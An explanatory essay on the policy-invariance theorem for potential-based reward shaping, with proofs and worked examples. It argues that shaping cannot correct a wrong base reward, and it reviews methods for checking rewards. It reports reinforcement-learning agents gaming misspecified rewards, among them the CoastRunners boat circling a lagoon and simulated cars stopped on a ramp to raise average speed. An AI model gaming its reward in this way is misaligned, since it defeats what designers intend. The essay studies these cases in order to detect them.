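# What the Policy-Invariance Guarantee of Potential-Based Reward Shaping Does Not Cover

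## What potential-based shaping guarantees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The rewards that define a task often come late or rarely, so designers add extra rewards as hints, a practice called reward shaping. These extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that one form of extra reward, potential-based shaping, never does this. A behaviour is optimal with these hints if and only if it is optimal without them. People still cite this theorem to call an added reward safe, but it proves less than "safe" suggests. Understanding why requires the exact statement, which depends on a few definitions.

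### Rewards, returns and values

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability P(s' | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s'. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each move gives a reward R(s, a, s'), called the base reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities.

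The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps off keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Two value functions measure how well a policy does. V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows the policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. An optimal policy's value functions are written V⋆ and Q⋆, and in each state the policy picks an action with the largest Q⋆.

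Shaping replaces the reward R with R' = R + F during training, where F is the shaping term, and leaves the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor unchanged. The designer still judges the result by R. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates two questions: when a solution of the shaped problem also solves the original one, and when the shaped problem is easier to solve. The 1999 theorem answers the first. There is less theory on the second, and most of it concerns particular constructions.

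### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that starts by wobbling at random is unlikely to reach the goal, so a reward for arrival alone would teach it almost nothing. In their first experiments, they therefore rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) quotes their account, including their admission that the reward function rewarded this behaviour.

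So the learning had worked correctly. The agent earns reward on the part of each circle where the bicycle moves towards the goal, receives no penalty on the part where it moves away, and can repeat the circle indefinitely.

*Shaping*, a set of lecture slides by Parr (2024), retells the story inaccurately. It puts the extra reward on balancing and explains the circles by the risk of turning towards the goal. That could also happen, but it is a different mistake. In the original case, the designers sensibly rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise movement away from it, and the potential form corrects that mistake.

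### The theorem and its proof

A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, usually an estimate of how promising the state is. A shaping term is potential-based if

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

A move to a more promising state adds roughly the rise in potential to the reward, and a move back subtracts roughly the same amount. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) splits the formula into the progress Φ(s') − Φ(s) and a correction −(1 − γ)Φ(s'). The correction is small when γ is close to 1, but the proof depends on it.

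Ng and colleagues proved that R and R + F have exactly the same optimal policies for any base reward and transition probabilities, a property called policy invariance. Φ need not be a good estimate of anything, and even random numbers would work. The 2025 course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, under the name "transformation method".

The proof is short. Take any run s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the shaping terms with their discounts:

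[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) between the second and third brackets, and so on down the line, which is why mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. After n steps two terms remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Now suppose that Φ is bounded, meaning that its size never exceeds some number B. Then the first term is at most γⁿB in size, and since γ is below 1 it shrinks to nothing as n grows. Over an unending run the shaping terms therefore add up to −Φ(s₀). (For tasks that end, designers usually set the potential of terminal states to zero, which has the same effect.)

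The sum of the shaping terms depends only on where the run began, so every policy's expected return from s₀ shifts by the same constant and the ranking of policies stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the parallel with physics that the word "potential" suggests. The work that gravity does on a hiker depends on the heights at which the walk starts and ends, not on the path between them, and potential-based shaping is independent of the path in the same way.

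### From returns to action values

The same argument gives something more useful than the bare theorem. Fix any policy, good or bad, and look at all the runs that begin in state s with action a. Shaping shifts the return of each of them by −Φ(s), so it shifts their average by −Φ(s) as well:

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s),

where the primes mark values under the shaped reward.

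For the optimal policy there is a second route, which Klassen sets out line by line. Q⋆ satisfies the Bellman equation, according to which the value of an action is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q⋆(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q⋆(s', a')],

with the maximum over the next action a'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the expectation:

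Q⋆(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q⋆(s', a') − Φ(s'))].

This is again a Bellman equation, with reward R + F and solution Q⋆ − Φ. It has only one solution when γ is below 1, so Q⋆ − Φ is the optimal action-value function of the shaped problem.

Φ(s) depends only on the state, so subtracting it from Q(s, a) shifts the value of every action in that state by the same amount, and the best action stays the best. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), does not change.

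Because the identity holds for every policy, shaping preserves the ranking of all policies from a given start state, as well as the differences between their returns. A policy that falls 5 short of the best return under R + F also falls exactly 5 short under R. This matters in practice because few learners find the exact optimum. If the start state is random, every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, the average of −Φ over the possible starts. Shaping can, however, change how states compare with each other. A state with V = 10 and Φ = 10 has V' = 0, and may now have a lower value than a state that used to be worse. The optimal policy stays the same because the shaping reward for moving between states offsets the change in their relative values.

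The identity also shows why V⋆ would be a good choice of Φ. If Φ = V⋆, then V'⋆ is zero everywhere, the future-value term drops out of the Bellman equation, and the agent can act optimally by taking whichever action has the highest expected immediate shaped reward. The designer doesn't know V⋆ in advance, but a rough estimate may still help. In one of the grid worlds that Klassen describes from the 1999 paper, each step gives a reward of −1, and an attempted move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. A step towards the goal therefore makes about 0.8 units of progress, so minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 is a fair estimate of V⋆. The experiments used this estimate, and also half of it, as potentials.

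### A four-state road

Klassen also gives a small version of the bicycle problem. Four states, s₁ to s₄, lie along a road, with the goal just beyond s₄. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each move one state forward or back, while the move from s₄ into the goal earns 100 and ends the run. To encourage the agent to head for the goal, a designer adds a bonus of 3 to every forward move between the four states. Klassen leaves out discounting, but setting γ = 0.999 keeps all the reward sums finite, so they can be compared.

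Under the base reward, an agent in s₃ that rides on to the goal gets a return of −1 + 0.999 × 100 = 98.9. If it shuttles between s₃ and s₄ forever, it gets −1 per step, for a return of −1000. With the one-way bonus, a forward move gives a reward of 2 and a backward move still gives −1. Each round trip then returns 2 − 0.999 = 1.001, and repeating it forever returns 1.001 / (1 − 0.999²), or about 500.8. Riding to the goal returns only 101.9, so the agent now gets a higher return by shuttling forever.

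Potential-based shaping can replace the bonus, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for s₁ to s₄ and 0 for the goal. The move from s₃ to s₄ then earns 0.999 × 9 − 6 = 2.991, nearly the old bonus. The move back earns −3.006, the penalty that was missing from the bicycle example. The final move into the goal earns −9 in shaping, but the total from s₃ is the same whether the agent finishes or cycles forever. Riding from s₃ to the goal collects 2.991 − 0.999 × 9 = −6. Each round trip between s₃ and s₄ collects 2.991 − 0.999 × 3.006, about −0.012, and the discounted sum of endless round trips is also −6. Both totals equal −Φ(s₃), as the proof requires.

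| Return from s₃ (γ = 0.999) | Base reward | With one-way bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride on to the goal | 98.9 | 101.9 | 92.9 |
| Shuttle between s₃ and s₄ for ever | −1000 | 500.8 | −1006 |

The return for reaching the goal is 1098.9 higher than the alternative's under both the base reward and potential-based shaping, but almost 400 lower with the bonus.

Parr uses zero-reward cycles as an intuition for potential-based shaping, and rightly limits it to the undiscounted case. With discounting, individual steps round a loop can still have positive shaping rewards, as the forward move above does, earning 2.991 on every round. Every step in a loop can even have a positive shaping reward. Let Φ be −100 in some state, let γ be 0.99, and let the agent stay there forever. Each step then has a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1, and the discounted total is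 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. An agent that leaves at once for a terminal state with zero potential collects the same 100 in a single step. Staying therefore gains nothing over leaving, and in this sense, as Bahrpeyma says, no policy can raise its shaped return by looping.

### Why no other form is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that if a shaping term does not have the potential form, adding it changes the optimal policy for some transition probabilities and some base reward.

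If a shaping term F adds up to the same discounted total along every infinite path from a given state, it must have the potential form. Let −Φ(s) be that total for state s. A path that begins with a step from s to s' has the total F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s'). This must equal −Φ(s), so F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s). So if F lacks the potential form, two paths from some state must have different totals, say 2 and 1. If the agent can choose between these paths and the base reward returns 0.5 more on the second, shaping changes the optimal choice from the second path, which was better by 0.5, to the first, which is now better by 0.5.

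The 1999 argument assumes that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so that any state might lead to any other. Real designers know more. Someone training an agent on a grid, for example, may not know where the walls are but does know that the agent cannot jump between opposite corners. Jenner and colleagues proved that such partial knowledge often does not widen the choice of safe shaping terms. Potential-based shaping with a bounded potential remains the only additive form that is safe across all environments consistent with the designer's knowledge, as long as that knowledge does not rule out that, wherever two different next states can follow a state, different actions lead to them. The argument above needs this condition so that the agent can choose between the two paths.

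Shaping rewards that are not potential-based can still leave the optimal policy unchanged in a particular environment. The one-way bonus on the four-state road does so if γ is lowered from 0.999 to 0.99, because shuttling forever from s₄ then returns about 49, while stepping into the goal returns 100. Shuttling becomes the better choice once γ rises above roughly 0.995, so the form of the bonus is not enough to determine whether it changes the optimal policy.

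*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a single, fully known environment. These include changing the reward on impossible transitions arbitrarily, and shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its expected reward the same. The general condition requires a function Ψ, which acts as the new optimal value function, such that the expected value of the new reward plus γΨ(s') never exceeds Ψ(s), and equals it for exactly the actions that were optimal before. Checking this condition in general requires knowing which actions are optimal, and a designer who knew that would have little need for shaping. Potential-based shaping is attractive because it doesn't require this knowledge.

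### What the proof takes as given

The theorem compares R + F with R. It does not compare R with what the designer wants from the agent. Potential-based shaping also cannot repair a poor base reward, because it adds the same discounted total to every episode from a given start. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, the agent can die in lava or reach a goal. Both kinds of episode collect the same discounted shaping total, so only the task reward distinguishes them. If the task reward had not distinguished them, no choice of Φ would have corrected this.

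The proof also requires every added reward term to have the potential form, because one term without it is enough to break the cancellation. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) claims no policy invariance for its generated rewards, because they omit the discount correction and may include penalties for stagnation. It adds that even a milestone bonus the agent can collect only once may change which trajectory has the highest return.

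Finally, the theorem describes optimal policies, not how a learner reaches one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) says the result concerns the fixed point of learning, not the rate of convergence, and warns that a bad Φ can slow learning arbitrarily. The identity Q' = Q − Φ relates exact values, but an agent in training has only estimates of them. A policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount under the shaped and base rewards, but the theorem does not limit how long a learner may take to close that gap.

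## A wrong base reward keeps its wrong optimum

Even if every added reward has the potential form and the learner finds the exact optimum, the agent may still do the wrong thing, because the base reward may poorly express the intended objective, meaning what the designer wants from the agent. In that case, potential-based shaping neither reduces nor increases the harm.

### Why the loss stays the same

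Let B(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the base reward, B'(π) its expected return under the shaped reward, and U(π) a measure of how well it serves the intended objective. The designer may be unable to write U down, but the argument only needs it to exist. Shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so a policy maximises B' if and only if it maximises B. Let π̂ be such a policy. The loss from training on the base reward instead of the intended objective is

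loss = max U(π) − U(π̂).

Φ does not appear in this formula. The first term depends only on the intended objective, and the second depends on the training reward only through π̂, which shaping does not change. If several policies tie for the highest base return, they still tie after shaping, so the best and worst losses among them stay the same.

The guarantee holds however large Φ is. Multiplying Φ by a million multiplies the common shift by a million but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A designer can therefore give very strong hints without changing which policies are optimal, but for the same reason cannot use hints of this form to correct a wrong base reward.

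The result also covers some agents that do not always pick the best action. A Boltzmann-rational policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage under optimal play and β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. Skalse and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves this policy unchanged, along with the maximum causal entropy policy, which trades some return for randomness. Shaping therefore does not change either policy's loss under the intended objective.

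### A boat race

Suppose a boat starts three steps from the finish line. It chooses once, at the start, between following the course and turning into a lagoon. The designer wants it to finish, which earns 10 points on the third step and ends the run. In the lagoon, the boat can circle forever, hitting a target on every third step for 4 points each time. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

Finishing returns 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. When the agent circles, the first target adds 0.9² × 4 = 3.24 to the return, and each later one is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 times the one before, so circling returns 3.24 / (1 − 0.729), or about 11.96. The optimal policy under this reward is therefore to circle, which returns about 3.86 more than finishing.

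A sensible potential to add is minus the distance to the finish, so Φ is −3 at the start, −2 and −1 at the next two points on the course, and 0 at the finish. The three steps of the race earn shaping rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1. With discounting, these total 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3. If every point in the lagoon is also at distance 3, each step there earns 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3, and circling forever earns a discounted total of 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3. Shaping therefore raises both returns by 3, and circling still returns about 3.86 more than finishing the race.

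The designer might try to strengthen the incentive to stay on the course by giving the last point before the finish a potential of 100, but the discounted total would still be 3. The step onto that point now earns 0.9 × 100 + 2 = 92, and the step off it, over the finish line, earns −100. The discounted total is therefore 1.2 + 82.8 − 81 = 3.

A Boltzmann-rational boat with β = 1 would finish about 2 per cent of the time under each of these rewards, because the advantage of finishing is −3.86 in every case.

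### Calling the targets guidance

So far the 4-point targets have been part of the base reward. The designer could instead say that the task is to finish, which earns 10 points, and that the targets are there to keep the boat moving along the course. The targets would then be shaping rewards, but not potential-based ones, because a hit earns 4 points that no later penalty cancels.

The designer can put the targets in potential form by giving the target's location a potential of 4 and every other location 0. Arriving at the target on the third step then earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and leaving it on the fourth earns −4. After discounting, the gain is 0.81 × 3.6 = 2.916 and the loss is 0.729 × 4 = 2.916, so they cancel. The same happens on every later lap. Circling now returns 0, and finishing returns 8.1.

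| Reward | Finish | Circle | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for finishing, 4 per target | 8.1 | 11.96 | Circle, by 3.86 |
| The same, with Φ = −distance | 11.1 | 14.96 | Circle, by 3.86 |
| The same, with that potential a thousand times larger | 3008.1 | 3011.96 | Circle, by 3.86 |
| 10 for finishing, targets in potential form | 8.1 | 0 | Finish, by 8.1 |

The two descriptions have the same water, boat and points, and differ only in which points the designer counts as the task. That choice determines whether the theorem preserves circling or rules out the bonus that causes it. The theorem preserves the optimum of whatever the designer chooses as the base reward, whether or not that choice is right.

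If the targets belong in the task but should be worth fewer points, the designer has to change the base reward. In this example, finishing becomes optimal once a target is worth less than 2.71 points. Subtracting 1.3 points from every hit would achieve this, and the correction works because it does not have the potential form.

Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, study corrections of this kind. They subtract a penalty, with its own weight β, that grows as an action's likely outcomes depart from a distribution of outcomes the designer prefers. They observe that whether to preserve the original policy depends on whether the preferences are guidance or an additional requirement of the task.

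In their smallest example, an agent makes a single choice. One action earns nothing and matches the preferred outcomes exactly. The other earns 1 point but has a penalty of log 4, about 1.39, which is multiplied by the weight β. The optimal choice switches from the second action to the first when β exceeds about 0.72. This switch is harmful if the preferences were only meant as hints, but it corrects the optimum if they were part of the task.

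Wu and colleagues also show that the penalty can reduce base return by at most β times the largest possible penalty, divided by 1 − γ. Potential-based shaping doesn't reduce base return at the optimum because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged, which is also why it can't correct a wrong base reward.

### The CoastRunners boat

The race above simplifies a real case from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers at the company trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress along the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so they added the game to an internal benchmark for racing.

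The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

In OpenAI's account, the researchers gave the agent the score as its objective, but the score was a poor stand-in for finishing the race. In this report's terms, the base reward was wrong. In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) instead call the points for targets a shaping reward. They use the case to illustrate how shaping can change the optimal policy if it is not potential-based.

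Both readings fit what happened, but they lead to different remedies. On Krakovna and colleagues' reading, the designer should put the targets in potential form. That only helps if there is a separate reward for finishing. With a base reward of zero, potential-based shaping gives every policy the same return from a given start, so the agent would have no reason to finish, or to do anything else in particular. The designer would still have to write a reward for finishing, which is the remedy that follows from OpenAI's reading.

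Research on self-driving cars has the same difficulty with labels. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained driving agents by reinforcement learning, and judged with confidence that 13 of them used reward shaping. They acknowledge that this was a judgement, because the line between true reward and shaping reward is not always clear when nobody has stated the true objective. The shaping rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, to overtake, to avoid changing lanes or to always steer straight. These heuristics for driving well can be bad advice, for example when a car ought to change lanes to keep away from a pedestrian.

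### What more capable agents do with a wrong reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) systematically studied how often a wrong base reward matters, and for which agents, which the boat example alone does not show. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID-19 epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment they wrote a "true" reward, which stood for the intended objective, and one or more proxy rewards that differed from it in a plausible way. Of the nine proxies, some gave a relevant quantity too little weight, and others measured the wrong quantity or measured the right one in too small an area. The researchers trained agents on the proxies and scored them by the true reward.

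Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agent's neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks led to a lower true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell abruptly at some threshold size, where the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. They call this a phase transition.

In one of these cases, from the traffic simulator, cars join a highway from a ramp and the agent controls some of them. The true reward penalises long average commutes, while the proxy rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, slightly slowing the traffic already on the highway. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The cars on the highway far outnumber those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. The average commute also rose, because the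 people in the stopped cars never arrived.

In the epidemic simulator, the proxy covered public health and the economy but left out the political cost of restrictions. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it meant restricting people before they could see any sign of an outbreak, which carried a political cost under the true reward.

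The insulin case is less clear-cut than the paper's tally suggests. The proxy measured the patient's health risk, and the true reward was based on the expected cost of treatment, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Agents with larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues take the position of a patient who needs the cheapest plan. A patient with good insurance might consider the proxy the true reward and not object to the extra insulin.

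In most cases, the proxy and true returns correlated positively across 30 runs of the same policy, even for policies that did badly on the true reward. Only the speed proxy in the merging task had a negative correlation. A designer who saw a positive correlation would have been falsely reassured about the proxy.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of rewards hackable if one policy can beat another under the first reward while doing worse under the second. It proves that, when the agent may choose among all randomised policies, essentially every useful proxy is hackable. According to the restatement in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), two rewards avoid outright disagreement only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. An imperfect base reward can still have a good optimum, since two rewards can disagree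 about mediocre policies and agree about the best. But a designer cannot count on this just because a proxy is roughly right or correlates well with the true reward.

A more recent experiment shows that trained people can easily write a wrong base reward. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set the reward for Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft should touch down between two flags. The participants chose the weights for a sum of eight given features. They could watch 15 pairs of video clips, with the better landing in each pair marked by an expert, and check whether the weights they tried gave the expert's preferred clip a higher return.

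The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward until learning had nearly converged. Among the five participants who had only this basic feedback, the average rate of landing on the pad was 20 per cent, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. Five rates between 0 and 100 per cent can only produce those two figures if one reward function worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. (The other six participants had an extra aid, which belongs with the methods of detection below.)

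None of these experiments added potential-based shaping, which could not have changed the optimal policies under any of these rewards.

### Does faster learning make it worse?

Designers use shaping to speed up learning, so if the base reward is wrong, the agent may reach the wrong behaviour sooner. Evidence only partly settles whether this makes things worse overall, and the rest is inference.

Another of Pan and colleagues' experiments, in Riverraid, gives the most direct evidence. The true reward favoured staying alive while flying smoothly, and the proxy put too little weight on smoothness. Both rewards rose early in training, but with further training the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell. The paper does not count this proxy among its five harmful ones. Pan and colleagues also gave driving agents finer control over acceleration, which left the proxy reward about the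 same and lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, more testing gave the agent better information about infections and slightly lowered the true reward.

But more capability did not always hurt. In a different Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks scored higher on both, because an agent that survived longer also passed more checkpoints.

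*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provides similar evidence from a set of small test environments. Each has a visible reward for training, and some also have a separate hidden function for measuring performance. Two deep reinforcement learning agents learned to optimise the visible reward quite well, but did poorly on the hidden function where it differed from the visible reward.

Pan and colleagues varied training time, network size, control and information, but not shaping, so extending their results to shaping is an inference. If shaping makes a learner more efficient, a shaped agent after a million steps may resemble an unshaped agent after several million. In the Riverraid experiment with the smoothness penalty, the shaped agent would then pass the peak of the true reward earlier. The inference assumes that the potential leads towards the optimum of the base reward. A potential that leads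 towards the intended goal instead, such as one based on distance to the finish line, can hide the fault in the base reward for a while.

Faster learning may also help, because a wrong reward does less harm if it is discovered on the first day of training than after deployment. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers who tune a reward by trial and error usually train for longer once they have settled on a final version. Bad behaviour that appears only late in training would then be missed during tuning, whereas a faster learner would show it in time. This advantage depends on somebody watching for the behaviour and recognising it. It is weaker for abrupt changes like those in the traffic simulator, where agents just below the size threshold gave little warning.

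Faster learning increases the harm from an unchecked agent, but it also makes the fault easier to find when someone does check. The loss at the optimum is the same however quickly the agent gets there.

### Checking the reward against easy judgements

Shaping cannot fix a wrong base reward, so the designer has to examine the base reward directly. A designer who cannot write down the correct reward can often still say which of two runs is better, and Knox and colleagues base one of their eight sanity checks for rewards on this. The designer calculates the returns of two runs that almost anyone would rank the same way. If the better run has the lower return, the reward is wrong.

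For driving, they compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They reviewed ten of the 19 papers in detail, and nine of those gave enough information to calculate the returns. In seven of the nine, the car that crashed had the higher return. This check needs no training, and it would also have exposed the flaw in the boat's reward, since circling returns 11.96 and finishing returns only 8.1, even though the designer knows that finishing is better.

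A reward can pass this check and still be reckless, so Knox and colleagues add a test of risk. Suppose that a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. The order is right. Now let p be the probability of a safe trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 5/6.

Under this reward, driving has a higher expected return than parking if the car completes more than five trips in six. At that threshold, the car crashes once for every five trips it completes. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway through on average, that is one crash every 55 kilometres.

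Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published rewards. None of them required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Under the most cautious of the nine, a car would be acceptable even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimated such a driver would. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, so real safety standards do not apply to it.

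A designer might have chosen a small crash penalty on purpose, because with a realistic one, an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that this confuses the task with the means of learning it. The base reward should contain the crash penalty that people would endorse. If the agent then refuses to drive, the designer can start it from a better policy, or add a separate, temporary shaping term that keeps the total penalty for a crash small at first and increases it as the agent improves. Unlike a crash penalty set too low in the base reward, this term can be removed at the end of training.

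Knox and colleagues also check for loopholes in what the agent has learned, for outcomes that the reward leaves out, and for outcomes that it counts twice. They treat trial-and-error tuning as a warning sign too. All eight research groups that described their reward design to them had adjusted the reward until the agent behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues accept this for a shaping term, which is part of the method of solving the problem. They object to tuning the base reward this way, because it defines the problem, unless watching the agent has changed the designer's view of what the task is.

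### Scoring a reward by its rankings

Two runs can prove a reward wrong, but they cannot show how wrong it is. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of runs, or pairs of gambles over runs, and the reward ranks the same pairs by expected return. The coefficient is

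(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q the number they rank in opposite ways. X counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y the pairs tied only for the person. The score is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Their worked example uses the returns of 10, 0 and −50 from above and adds a gamble in which the car arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes otherwise. The gamble's expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but a person would probably rather leave the car parked. The person and the reward therefore agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, which gives (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

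Potential-based shaping does not affect the score if the two options in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient and also necessary, because shaping can reorder runs that start in different states. With matched starts, a designer can score a reward without removing the shaping. If the only pair compares finishing with circling, the boat's reward scores −1 with any potential or none.

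The choice of runs matters more than the formula. A coefficient computed from a narrow set of runs can miss faults elsewhere, as Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge. If the CoastRunners researchers had ranked only ordinary laps of the course, higher game scores might well have gone with better racing, giving a high coefficient. They needed a run from the lagoon, but had no reason to look for one until the agent found it. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied runs from agents partly trained on different rewards, which makes finding such a run more likely but does not guarantee it.

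In their study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for a small grid world. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The expert ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so participants had a cleaner guide than real human judgements would give.

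The later Lunar Lander study used a human expert's choices and asked people to set the weights themselves. Six participants saw the coefficient after each change, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the five who did not see it. Muslimani and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but the groups were tiny and the standard errors were close to 20 percentage points. Participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

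If these checks miss the fault, the designer may still detect it in the trained agent. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors on five tasks. Each compared an agent's choices with those of a trusted agent of moderate ability and flagged large differences. On a scale where 50 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect separation of acceptable agents from problematic ones, each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, although the best results were close to 90.

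### Measuring the distance between rewards

Another group of methods compares two reward functions directly, without human rankings or trained agents. Potential-based shaping can change every number in a reward without changing the task, so subtracting one reward from the other does not show whether the two define different tasks. A useful distance has to treat a reward and its shaped versions as the same reward, which is why *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls policy invariance crucial for such comparisons.

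Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that does this. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where S and S' are states drawn independently from the same distribution, and A is a random action. To see what happens to shaping, put γΦ(s') − Φ(s) in place of R and let m be the average potential of a random state. The four terms become

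γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ(γm − Φ(s')) − (γm − Φ(s)) − γ(γm − m),

and everything cancels. The shaping contributes nothing to the standard form, whatever the potential. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 when the rewards differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, and 1 when the standard forms are exact opposites.

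Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much return an agent can lose under one by following the optimal policy for the other. The limit is useful only if the transitions used to compute the distance cover those the optimal policies would produce. Drawing states independently also produces transitions that cannot happen in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a reward function learned from data may give inaccurate values for these transitions, because its training data included nothing like them.

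The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues use the environment's actual transition probabilities. They rest on a theorem that two rewards rank all policies in an environment identically if and only if they differ by potential-based shaping, a positive scale factor, and changes that leave each action's expected reward the same. A STARC distance removes exactly these differences and measures what is left. One way to remove the shaping is to subtract V(s) and add γV(s') for some fixed policy's value function V, which is potential-based shaping with V as the potential. Skalse and colleagues proved that their distances bound the worst-case loss from above and below, so the loss is small when the distance is small and large when the distance is large. They also showed that EPIC gives neither bound on the loss as they define it.

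Either method gives a distance of zero between the boat's original reward and the version with the distance potential. That is correct, but it doesn't reveal the fault. To measure the fault, the designer would have to compare the original reward with one given only for finishing, and a designer who had that second reward could train on it instead. Gleave and colleagues concede that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing several learned rewards and placing more trust in a large group that agrees, though rewards learned from similar data could share a mistake.

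STARC distances are more useful for checking a designer's claim that a shaping term is harmless guidance, by comparing the base reward with the base reward plus the shaping term. The distance would not be zero if the boat's raw 4-point bonus were added to a reward for finishing.

### The reply that shaping was never meant to do this

A defender of the theorem can fairly say that a wrong base reward is the designer's mistake, not a fault in the theorem. Shaping was meant to make a given task easier to learn without changing the task, and the potential form does that. If the result depended on whether the base reward was well chosen, it would no longer hold for every reward, and a designer could use it only after settling that question, which is the hardest one.

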